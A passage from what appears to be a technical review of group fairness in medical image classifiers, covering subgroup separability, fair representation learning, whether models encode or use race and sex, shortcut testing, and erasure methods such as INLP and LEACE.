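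Experiments by Parikh and colleagues on census data showed that networks sometimes keep more information about a group than they need to predict the label. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect a loss of accuracy when a developer removes all information about a group, including what helps to predict the label, but a weaker reason when the developer removes only what the network doesn't need.

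### How easily a model can tell groups apart

A network can use a sensitive attribute only if the image reveals it. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) define subgroup separability as how easily a person's group can be identified from the input. They measured it by training networks to predict the group and calculating the networks' AUROC on new images. Their five datasets had one to three sensitive attributes each, for a total of eleven dataset-attribute pairs.

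| Dataset | Images | Sex | Age (under 60 or older) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Back of the eye | 0.64 | 0.81 | – |
| HAM10000 | Skin | 0.72 | 0.80 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin | – | – | 0.89 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| MIMIC | Chest X-ray | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

*AUROC for predicting the group.*

Separability determines what a network learns from biased labels. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the chance of a positive label as an average over the groups, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to each:

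P(label | image) = Σ P(label | image, group) × P(group | image)

In the recruiting example, a model given each applicant's sex rejected every capable woman, while a model without that information accepted capable people of both sexes. An image network trained on biased labels behaves like the first model if the image reveals the group and like the second if it does not.

Low separability does not always protect the mislabelled group. If women had made up 90% of the capable applicants, only 46% of capable applicants would have had a positive label, and a model that could not tell the sexes apart would have rejected everyone. Comparing the groups would then have revealed no unfairness, because the bias would have harmed both equally.

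Jones and colleagues tested this on the eleven pairs by marking a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, then comparing networks trained on these labels with networks trained on the original ones. Where separability was below 0.9, neither group lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. As separability increased, accuracy fell further in the mislabelled group and stayed mostly steady in the other.

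### What 660 training runs found

In their later study, Jones and colleagues used the same eleven pairs to find out when fair representation learning beats standard training. They treated the original datasets as unbiased and made three biased versions of each by altering half of the ill patients in one group:

- For a difference in presentation, they made the images less sharp.
- For a difference in prevalence, they removed the patients from the dataset.
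- For a difference in annotation, they changed the labels to healthy.

They compared standard training with a common adversarial method for removing the attribute, and also tested a class-conditional method. They used four versions of each dataset and ran each method five times, for a total of 660 training runs. The main measure was each group's difference in accuracy between removal and standard training.

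On in-distribution tests, accuracy stayed about the same or fell in both groups for all eleven pairs after removal, and the largest losses came where separability was low. Jones and colleagues suggest that when the group is only faintly visible in an image, the features that indicate the group are hard to separate from those that indicate the disease.

These results agree with the theorem but don't test it directly. The researchers made this comparison only on the original datasets, which they treated as unbiased. If those datasets were unbiased, they would contain no useful sensitive information, and removal could in principle have been harmless. Accuracy still fell, so either the original data were already biased, which the researchers consider likely for at least some of the datasets, or adversarial training damaged features that the task needed. The second possibility would support the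 view that the loss comes from how models learn.

They then trained on the biased versions and tested on the original data. Removal improved accuracy only when the bias was a difference in presentation and separability was high. In those cases, accuracy rose for the group whose images they had blurred and stayed about the same for the other group. Removal helped little when the difference was in prevalence or annotation. When separability was low, removal substantially reduced accuracy in both groups, regardless of the kind of bias. The class-conditional method showed the same trends.

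*No Fair Lunch* had suggested nearly the opposite. In it, Jones and colleagues considered fair representation learning a plausible remedy for differences in prevalence and thought that hidden differences in presentation might explain why it often failed. One reason it did poorly with prevalence is that when base rates differ, removing all group information also removes evidence of disease. But this cannot be the only reason, because class-conditional methods avoid the problem and did no better.

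The success with presentation may also be specific to the experiment. Blurring an image is a much simpler change than catching a disease at a later stage, and may be easier for a network to ignore.

The role of separability is uncertain too. All six pairs with a separability above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and none of the other five are. The eye dataset has the lowest separability and is also the smallest. The researchers used the same removal strength for every dataset, which may have suited the large X-ray collections better than the small datasets. Separability, dataset size or image type could each explain the pattern. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying how clearly one set of images reveals the group.

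### Fairness at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues, whose work on enlarged hearts came up at the start, studied how models perform when they move to real hospitals instead of an artificial test set. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four tasks (recognising an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or a healthy scan) and four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race). For each pairing of task and attribute, they used six training methods, twelve settings and three random starts. They then tested the models on five other X-ray collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

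They measured fairness by the errors most likely to delay treatment, which are missing a disease and calling an ill patient healthy. With standard training, the gap in error rates between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points. In Boston, the methods described earlier closed such gaps with little loss of AUROC.

A model that ranked patients well in Boston usually did so elsewhere too, but its fairness in Boston was often a poor predictor of its fairness elsewhere. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues correlated the models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps at the other hospitals. The correlation was 0.98 when the task was detecting fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, so models that were fairer in Boston were also fairer elsewhere. It was −0.50 when the task was detecting a collapsed lung and the attribute was sex and race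 combined, so fairer models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

Fairness can fail to transfer because a move affects one group more than another. The gap at the new hospital equals the old gap plus the difference between the groups' changes in error:

new gap = old gap + (change for women − change for men)

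One model, trained in California to recognise healthy scans, wrongly labelled ill men and women there as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A developer could not have foreseen this from the Californian results.

Developers usually have to choose a model before they have data from the new hospital, so Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing one using only data from the original hospital in Boston. They considered only models whose AUROC was within 5% of the best standard model's. For each way of choosing, they measured how much the chosen model's fairness gap exceeded that of the fairest available model, and averaged the difference over 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model whose representation revealed the least about the attribute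 gave smaller gaps than choosing the model that was fairest on the Boston data. Among training methods, adversarial removal gave the smallest average gap.

There is less evidence for race than for age and sex. Only two of the six collections include race, and one of them is the Boston collection that supplied the training data. Every test of racial fairness at a new hospital therefore used the other one, from California.

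### Whether the two studies conflict

Yang and colleagues found that models that revealed less about patients were fairer at other hospitals, whereas Jones and colleagues found that removing sensitive information usually failed to improve accuracy. Both results can be true because the first concerns fairness and the second concerns accuracy. Suppose one model detects a disease in 90% of ill men and 80% of ill women, and another detects it in 78% of both. The second model has no fairness gap, but it misses more cases among both men and women. Yang and colleagues warn that enforcing equal error rates can have this effect. Their limit on AUROC rules out a large loss of overall performance but allows a small one.

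The studies also agree on chest X-rays, where they overlap most closely. Chest X-rays reveal age, sex and race very clearly, and Jones and colleagues found that removing this information from such images did little harm and sometimes helped the disadvantaged group. Yang and colleagues also found small in-distribution losses. Jones and colleagues got their worst results on photographs of eyes and skin. Yang and colleagues included a dataset of each, but did not test whether the fairness of models trained on them carried over to other hospitals.

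The amount of information removed also matters. The theorem assumes that no information about the group remains, whereas Yang and colleagues compared models that encoded different amounts of it. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the benefits reported in earlier studies came from incomplete removal, which may keep a network from relying too heavily on the attribute without erasing information it uses to predict accurately. This would explain how reducing demographic information could help at new hospitals even though removing all of it would do harm.

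Jones and colleagues tested on data without the bias they had added, whereas a real hospital has biases of its own. Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the hospitals in how common the diseases were and in the images. A smaller gap at such a hospital shows that a model's errors there are more equal, according to that hospital's labels, but the model may still have learned features other than those of the disease.

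Jones and colleagues caution against removing sensitive information when a model will serve patients like those in its training data, while Yang and colleagues recommend considering it when the model will be used on a different population. A developer could follow both recommendations, but would first need to find out which situation applies.

### The data that would settle it

The most direct test for a particular use is to compare models with and without the sensitive information on patients from the place where doctors will use them. The test data would need to record each patient's group, include enough ill patients from every group, and have labels that do not depend on the group, such as confirmed outcomes or the judgements of several doctors who follow the same criteria. If the model with the sensitive information is more accurate for every group on such data, removing that information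 causes a real loss of accuracy there.

How patients enter the data also matters. Pfohl and colleagues show that if selection depends only on the inputs or the group, the best possible model for the selected patients is also right for the whole population, as long as group is one of its inputs. A skin clinic that sees fewer Black patients, whatever their condition, could therefore still supply useful data about their risk. But if it saw Black patients only after another doctor had confirmed cancer, a model trained on its records would overestimate the risk for Black patients in general.

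Even in representative data, a gap in accuracy between groups is not enough to show that a model is flawed. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best possible model usually performs differently across groups when their risk factors or symptoms differ. The useful comparison is therefore between two models on the same group.

Other evidence could show which kind of difference is present. A survey of the general population could show whether a disease is really more common in one group. Scans of patients at the same confirmed stage could show whether the disease looks different between groups, and new labels from doctors who do not know the patient's group could show whether the original labels followed different criteria. Even if a difference is real, someone has to judge whether the model should use it. Yang and colleagues point out that race may be linked to disease through social and economic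 conditions, which vary between places and over time.

Such data are rare. Many collections do not record race, and some get their labels automatically from written reports. Diseases can also be too uncommon to compare groups reliably. In the Vietnamese collection, only about 44 of 6,354 X-rays (0.7%) show a collapsed lung. If half of those were of women, missing one more case would raise the miss rate for women by more than four percentage points. There was also little regulatory pressure to collect better data when Yang and colleagues published their study in 2024, because the US medical device regulator did not require tests at outside hospitals.

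Jones and colleagues add that researchers rarely know every bias in a real dataset, and that anyone with an unbiased dataset could train on it without removing any information. This is why their experiments, like many others, added artificial bias to existing data. But the point about training applies only to large datasets. Carefully labelled data from a few thousand patients may be too little to train a network from scratch, yet enough to show which of two existing networks makes fewer mistakes for each group.

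## Whether a model that encodes sensitive information also uses it

If a model does not use a patient's race, removing information about race should not make it less accurate. If accuracy falls anyway, the removal must have damaged something else. To explain a drop in accuracy, researchers therefore need to know whether the model was using the sensitive attribute. They have often checked whether they can recover the attribute from the model's representation, but recovering it is only weak evidence that the model uses it, because a network can encode information without using it.

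### How probing works

Researchers call this check probing. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced a linear version for studying the layers inside a network, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its limitations. For a disease detector, it has four steps:

1. Train a network to detect the disease.
2. Remove its final layer and freeze the rest, so that the remaining weights no longer change.
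3. Pass X-rays through the frozen network and train a small new classifier, the probe, to predict the attribute from the representation.
4. Measure the probe's AUROC on new patients.

A high AUROC shows that the information is present. It does not show that the diagnosis depends on it, because the probe learns its own weights, which may be quite different from those of the layer that predicts disease. Suppose d is +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, g is +1 for men and −1 for women, and the representation consists of two numbers:

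z₁ = d + g

z₂ = d − g

A model can encode a patient's sex without using it for diagnosis. Suppose d is 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, g is 1 for men and −1 for women, and the model represents each patient with z₁ = d + g and z₂ = d − g. The disease layer adds these values and gets 2d, while a probe for sex subtracts z₂ from z₁ and gets 2g. Both are always correct, and changing only the patient's sex would not change the diagnosis. Deleting z₂ to remove sex could still harm accuracy, because an ill woman and a healthy man would then both have a representation of 0.

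A probe can also succeed because it detects the disease. In the opening hospital example, where 40% of men and 20% of women are ill, a perfect detector's output alone predicts sex with an AUROC of 0.60. Within the ill or the healthy group alone, the same output has an AUROC of 0.5.

### Race in medical images

Much of the debate about encoding and use began with Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The X-ray and CT networks also worked on images from hospitals that were not in their training data.

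No simple explanation accounted for the networks' ability to recognise race in X-rays. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the networks still reached 0.91 to 0.95. They could even recognise race in images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Networks trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases did less well, with an AUROC of 0.75 for Black patients, so differences in disease may supply part of the signal.

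A network can also predict race from other differences between patients. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell white patients from others in ultrasound videos of the heart. They varied how closely race correlated with age or sex in the training data, and the AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. At one extreme, all the white patients were men and all the others were women, so a network could succeed by recognising sex. A probe for race may likewise be detecting age, sex or illness.

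Researchers had trained all these networks to predict race. In *Reading Race*, an early version of the study by Gichoya and colleagues, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) probed a network trained to detect disease on chest X-rays to see whether it also encoded race. The probe predicted race with an AUROC of 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for white patients. They concluded that such models are likely to "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The published paper makes a similar inference from the networks' ability to recognise race and earlier reports that X-ray models perform unequally across racial groups.

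Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, made a similar argument about CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and doctors' reports. CheXzero missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. A probe recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.92 and identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while three radiologists did only slightly better than chance at identifying race. They suggest that this encoding could explain the unequal diagnoses, but a model can encode race and make unequal errors without the encoding causing the errors.

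### Probing networks that never learned about race

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues tested how much can be concluded from a successful probe. They probed an ordinary disease detector and three networks that had little or no opportunity to learn about race from X-rays.

| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
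|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detector, trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detector, trained on white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

*AUROC for predicting race from CheXpert X-rays, with each group compared to the rest.*

The probe predicted race as well from a network trained only on everyday photographs as from a disease detector, so its success is not evidence that training to detect disease made the network encode race. The result also does not show that disease detectors do not use race, because their final layers could use the same features as the probe.

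Glocker and colleagues also looked for signs of use by training one network to predict disease, sex and race together. They reasoned that if race were relevant to the diagnosis, learning to predict it should improve disease detection. The joint network's AUROC for disease stayed within about 0.01 of the ordinary detector's. Joint training might also fail to help if the ordinary detector already used race, but they argue that race should then be about as easy to recover from that detector as from the joint network. The AUROC of a probe for race was about 0.17 lower on the ordinary detector. This makes heavy use of race less likely, though a detector could still use a small part of the information.

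Glocker and colleagues also checked whether the makeup of the test data explained the unequal error rates. In CheXpert, the detector wrongly labelled 23% of ill Black patients as healthy, compared with 20% of ill white patients. When they resampled the test data so that the groups matched in age and rates of disease, both figures were 20%. A gap remained for fluid around the lungs, where the detector found 72% of cases among Black patients and 78% among white patients. They found no strong evidence that race caused this gap, but they could not rule out a weak effect.

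### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, turned the question into an experiment. They changed how strongly a network encoded an attribute and checked whether its unfairness changed too. Their main example was age in networks that detect fluid around the lungs:

1. They froze a trained detector and used a linear probe to predict patients' ages. Its average error was 11.9 years, between the 6.4 years of a network trained to predict age and the 13.6 years that came from guessing the average age for everyone.
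2. They gave the detector a second output that predicted age, and multiplied that output's training signal by a constant. A positive constant made the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one made it encode age more weakly.
3. They trained 125 networks, using 25 constants with five random starts each.
4. For each network, they measured the probe's error, the AUROC for disease, and how steeply the true and false positive rates changed with age. They used the average steepness as their measure of unfairness.
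5. They left out networks with an AUROC below 0.8 and calculated the rank correlation between the probe's error and unfairness.

A negative correlation means that networks encoding less about age were fairer, which is the sign of a shortcut. To check that the test could detect a shortcut, Brown and colleagues also made two versions of the data by leaving out some patients. Ill patients were much older than healthy ones in one version and about the same age in the other.

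| Training data | Average age difference, ill and healthy | AUROC for disease | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 |
| Balanced | About 0 | 0.883 | 0.116 (not significant) |

The test found a weak shortcut in the original data, a strong one in the biased data and none in the balanced data. The networks trained on the biased data also had the highest AUROC, because age was a more useful clue there. Making those networks encode less about age roughly halved their unfairness and slightly lowered their AUROC, as we would expect if the lost accuracy had come from the shortcut.

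How strongly a network encoded age was a poor guide to how unfair it was. Brown and colleagues compared networks from which a probe could predict age equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The networks' performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and 47% after biased training.

Weakening a model's encoding of sensitive information does not always reduce its accuracy. Networks that detect an enlarged heart tended to have larger differences in error rates between Black and white patients when they encoded race more strongly, with a correlation of 0.469. Some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original network.

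Unfairness can also have other causes. A network for identifying skin conditions encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older patients, among whom acne is less common. Yet changing how strongly the network encoded age had no statistically significant effect on unfairness. Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different in older patients, or that the labels or images for those patients may be worse. However, the correlation for acne (−0.177, p = 0.075) was close to the one that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data (−0.224, p = 0.016).

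Shortcut testing changes the encoding directly, so it is better evidence of use than a correlation between encoding and fairness gaps, like the one Yang and colleagues reported in their 2024 study of X-ray models. But it shows only whether a shortcut is present, not how large its effect is, and it could miss a network that uses age in a way that leaves error rates equal. The altered training signal may also change features unrelated to age.

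### What happens when the encoding is removed

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared sensitive attributes with medical conditions, using 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients and six large pretrained networks. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they subtracted the part of each network's representation that a linear model could predict from that characteristic. They then trained a new linear classifier for each of ten X-ray findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and measured how far its AUROC fell.

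| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | Average fall in AUROC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to recover than sex or race, but removing it lowered the model's AUROC at least ten times as much. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding in the patients' records best predicted the drop, explaining 50.6% of the variation. The probe's AUROC explained only another 0.6 percentage points among the characteristics with two values. Age was easy to recover and strongly related to the findings, and removing it lowered the model's AUROC by 0.012.

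Removing race did not make performance more equal either. The difference in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups averaged 0.071 before removal and 0.070 after. When Kim and colleagues examined CheXzero, removing race lowered its AUROC by only 0.0013, although its gap between racial groups was 0.059. Some of these gaps probably reflect chance variation in small groups, since the groups' AUROCs were all between 0.752 and 0.767 when averaged across findings.

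These results are good evidence that the classifiers did not need a linear signal of race or sex, but weaker evidence that they had not used one, because Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal. If the original classifier had relied on race, the new one could have relied on other features instead. The removal was also incomplete, since a small nonlinear network could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. A further test, which used nonlinear removal on five of the characteristics, again found the smallest effects for sex and race, though these were not zero.

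### Patients with the same diagnosis

If a probe recovers sex only because more men than women are ill, it should fail among patients with the same diagnosis. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *SHORTKIT-ML*. They applied 13 methods for detecting shortcuts, including probes, clustering and fairness measures, to the representations of several pretrained networks and counted how many methods flagged each attribute.

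Among CheXpert patients with the same diagnosis, an average of 6.6 of the 13 methods flagged sex and 6.3 flagged race. Three of the methods falsely detected a signal every time they were tested on artificial data that contained none. Without those three, the averages were 3.6 out of ten for sex and 3.3 for race. In MIMIC, a collection from Boston, the average for sex was 4.0 out of ten, and there were too few non-white patients with each diagnosis to assess race reliably.

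The remaining counts suggest that differences in disease rates do not fully explain the encoding, but the methods are crude. They gave identical patterns for age and race in every network, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to the cut-offs for raising an alarm. Their probes also failed to detect race, which probes in the earlier studies had detected. The small samples (2,000 images or fewer) and the choice of cut-off may explain the difference.

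Among patients with the same diagnosis, a network could encode sex simply because men's and women's chests look different. *SHORTKIT-ML* defines a shortcut as information about the sensitive attribute that remains once the diagnosis is known, so a shortcut need not affect predictions. Cajas and colleagues therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as proof that a model relies on the attribute.

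### Sex and race in Alzheimer's scans

Another way to test whether a model uses an attribute is to change how the attribute and the disease are correlated in the training data. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues did this with brain MRI scans in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025). They first confirmed that networks could recognise sex and race from the scans. In their Alzheimer's dataset, the F1 scores for sex were 0.87 to 0.93. For race, they were 0.98 for white people and 0.77 to 0.81 for Black people, of whom there were only 17 in the test set.

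They then trained networks to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. In the biased training sets for sex, most people with the disease were one sex and most healthy people were the other. The test sets reversed this pattern. The networks trained on biased data did worse than networks trained and tested on similar mixes of patients, particularly at recognising Alzheimer's disease. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones. The drop was smaller for race, probably because the shortage of Black patients limited how far the mix could change.

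A shortcut would produce these results, but a network might also do badly on a rare combination because it had seen too few examples. Achara and colleagues therefore compared the brain regions that became more important after biased training with those that mattered most for recognising sex or race. For one type of network, the rank correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 in two experiments on sex and 0.32 in the experiment on race. For another type, they were 0.66, 0.67 and 0.08 respectively. Both sides of the comparison subtract the same baseline, which could itself create some correlation. In a test that allowed for this, only the correlation in the first experiment on sex was significant for both types of network.

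Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to portraits and chest X-rays in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They also found that weakening the influence of the suspect regions at test time could reduce the disadvantage of the worst-served group. This is stronger evidence of use than a similarity between maps, because they changed the input to the prediction and measured the effect. The experiments with biased training sets show that networks can learn to use sex when it is strongly tied to the disease, but not how much a network trained on an ordinary collection uses it.

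### What a convincing test requires

A convincing test of whether a model uses a sensitive attribute must change the attribute or its encoding and measure how the predictions change. It must also compare patients with the same diagnosis, because otherwise a difference in disease rates could be mistaken for use of the attribute. Brown and colleagues meet both requirements by changing the encoding and measuring true positive rates among ill patients and false positive rates among healthy ones.

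The change must also leave other information intact. Suppose a detector gives an average score of 0.80 to ill men and 0.70 to ill women, and both averages become 0.75 when researchers remove the encoding of sex. If removing an unrelated, similarly sized part of the representation leaves the scores at 0.80 and 0.70, the detector was probably using the encoding of sex. If both removals have the same effect, general damage to the network is a more likely explanation. Kim and colleagues included a control of this kind in their nonlinear test.

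Researchers can test whether an existing model uses an attribute by removing the attribute and keeping the final layer fixed. If they retrain the final layer after the removal, they test whether a model needs the attribute to do the task well. The two tests can give different results when a network relies on a shortcut but also contains the features it should be using, like the bird networks described earlier.

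## Whether sensitive information can be erased without erasing anything else

The numbers in a representation that encode a sensitive attribute usually encode other information too. In the earlier example with z₁ = d + g and z₂ = d − g, where d is the diagnosis and g is the patient's sex, deleting z₂ damaged the diagnosis too. Removing the difference z₁ − z₂ = 2g and keeping the sum z₁ + z₂ = 2d would have erased sex and left the diagnosis intact. Erasure aims to find combinations like this difference, whose removal erases the sensitive attribute without harming the task. In real data there may be none, and a method may miss one that exists.

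### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training, described earlier, is meant to remove the attribute while the network is learning its task. The network and its adversary train against each other, ideally until the adversary does no better than chance. But an adversary at chance is weak evidence that the information is gone, because another classifier may still be able to recover it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers against an adversary that guessed the writer's demographic attributes. After the adversary fell to chance, they trained a new classifier on the finished representations, and it recovered the attributes with substantially higher accuracy across several tasks, attributes and datasets.

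### Removing one direction at a time

Other methods leave the trained network alone and edit its representation afterwards. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representation. Its weights w define a direction.
2. Remove each representation's component in that direction: x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w.
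3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common group.
4. Retrain the task's final layer on the edited representations.

In the example with z₁ and z₂, a classifier for sex has weights (1, −1). An ill man has the representation (2, 0) and an ill woman (0, 2). One projection maps both to (1, 1) and healthy patients of both sexes to (−1, −1), which removes sex from the representation and leaves the diagnosis intact.

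Real representations usually reveal an attribute in many directions, so one round of INLP is not enough. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Before INLP, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words with male associations from words with female ones. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier was right 49.3% of the time, but a small neural network was still right 85.0% of the time.

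### How much of the task goes with it

How much a projection harms the task depends on the angle between the attribute's direction and the task's direction. Suppose a representation describes each patient with two numbers, which place the patient on a plane. The average ill patient and the average healthy patient of the same sex are 2 units apart, and individuals scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Ill and healthy patients are equally common, and disease is unrelated to sex. A classifier given both the representation and the patient's sex can then be right 84% of the time.

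We now project the points so that the average man and the average woman coincide. If the line between those two averages meets the line between the average ill patient and the average healthy patient at an angle θ, the projection reduces the distance between the ill and healthy averages from 2 to 2 × sin θ. This removes a share cos² θ of the squared distance.

| Angle between the directions | Distance left | Squared distance removed | Accuracy afterwards |
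|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (perpendicular) | 2.00 | 0% | 84% |
| 60° | 1.73 | 25% | 81% |
| 30° | 1.00 | 75% | 69% |
| 0° (parallel) | 0 | 100% | 50% |

When the sensitive direction is 60 degrees from the diagnostic one, erasing it weakens the diagnostic signal only mildly, which is one reason erasure often seems to do little harm. When the two directions are parallel, erasure removes the diagnostic signal completely.

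A correlation between sex and disease changes the angle. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and the sexes also differ by 2 units, but 75% of the men are ill and 25% of the women. The average man now differs from the average woman by 2 units in the sex direction and, because more men are ill, by 1 unit in the disease direction. The line between the averages is now about 63 degrees from the disease direction, so projecting it away removes 20% of the squared distance between ill and healthy.

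The tilt is larger when the representation encodes sex only weakly. If the sexes differ by 0.5 units instead of 2, the projection removes 80%. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues found the largest losses in images that reveal the group least clearly, although they used adversarial training rather than projection.

### Erasing with the least change

INLP finds its directions by trial and error. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a formula that does the job in one step, based on a theorem about when linear classifiers fail. They proved that no linear classifier can predict an attribute better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average representation. One half of the proof is short:

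1. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation.
2. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, giving everyone in a group that average score never increases the group's average loss (Jensen's inequality).
3. If all groups have the same average representation, this means giving everyone the same score. A constant guess therefore does at least as well as any linear classifier.

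For an attribute with two values, removing the one direction in which the group averages differ is enough. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one such projection hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

There are many ways to make the averages equal, and LEACE uses the one that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new. Its formula is

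r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − average of x)

W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction (whitening), P picks out the part correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the data completes the erasure. This changes the data as little as possible under every measure of squared distance that comes from an inner product, including those that weight some directions more than others.

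Belrose and colleagues illustrate how LEACE differs from an ordinary projection with four points: (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). Each point's attribute is its second number minus its first. The average points for the two attribute values differ only in the second number. An ordinary projection sets that number to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with the first number, giving (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, −1). This hides the attribute equally well, but the mean squared change is only 1 because the first number partly predicts the second.

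The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and it is exact only on the data used to fit the formula. "Least change" refers to the change in the representation as a whole. The formula doesn't use the task's labels, so even a small overall change can alter the numbers the task depends on.

### Classifiers that point the wrong way

INLP depends on its attribute classifier using only the attribute's own features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that the classifier may also use the task's features, even when the attribute's features alone would give perfect accuracy. This can happen because training favours a large margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples, and using the task's features can increase it.

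Suppose one number encodes gender, positive for men and negative for women, and another encodes profession. For most people the two numbers are equal, at (1, 1) or (−1, −1). For the rest they have opposite signs, but the gender number is further from zero, at (3, −1) or (−3, 1). A classifier that uses only the first number identifies everyone's gender correctly with a margin of 1. A classifier that adds the two numbers is also always correct, but has a margin of 1.41, so training selects it.

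INLP then removes the sum. Everyone at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) moves to (0, 0), so a classifier for profession can no longer tell these two groups apart. The others move to (2, −2) and (−2, 2), where their gender is still easy to identify. A second round removes the remaining direction, which moves everyone to (0, 0).

To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the attribute, so the attribute could not help predict the label. A good erasure method should leave such classifiers unchanged. The datasets were pairs of sentences in which negation words are a cue to contradiction, tweets annotated with the author's gender, and tweets annotated with the author's race. When the attribute and the label were correlated in the data given to INLP, repeated projection reduced the sentence-pair classifier to chance accuracy and both tweet classifiers to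 less than 60% accuracy. In an artificial text task, stopping early avoided this collapse but could leave the classifier more dependent on the unwanted cue than before.

Adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words but did not eliminate it, and it made no significant difference on the tweets. When Kumar and colleagues applied it to a classifier that barely used the negation cue, the classifier began to use the cue more.

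Some researchers erase a feature with INLP and treat a fall in accuracy as proof that the model was using it. Kumar and colleagues found that accuracy also fell in models that were not using the erased feature. In most of these tests they kept the final classifier fixed, which is suitable for testing whether a model uses a feature but exaggerates how much accuracy a developer would lose after retraining the classifier.

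### When the label reveals the attribute

LEACE uses group averages instead of training a classifier for the attribute, but the differences between those averages partly reflect the task label when the label's base rates differ between groups. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that, when base rates differ, a representation that keeps a linear signal about the label cannot have equal group averages both overall and among people with the same label. This is a linear version of the conflict between marginal and class-conditional invariance.

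In the example where 75% of men and 25% of women are ill, the projection leaves one number for each patient. Ignoring individual scatter, and on a convenient scale, this number is 1 for ill men, 3 for ill women, −3 for healthy men and −1 for healthy women. The average is 0 for both sexes, so the erasure has worked as intended. But anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can now tell the patient's sex from the number. The projection also makes ill men and healthy women, the two most common kinds of patient, the hardest ill and healthy groups to tell apart.

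He and colleagues derived a formula for this cost. If the base rates differ by β and the AUROC within each group is a, then the AUROC for comparing an ill patient from the higher-rate group with a healthy patient from the lower-rate group becomes

Φ((1 − β) × Φ⁻¹(a))

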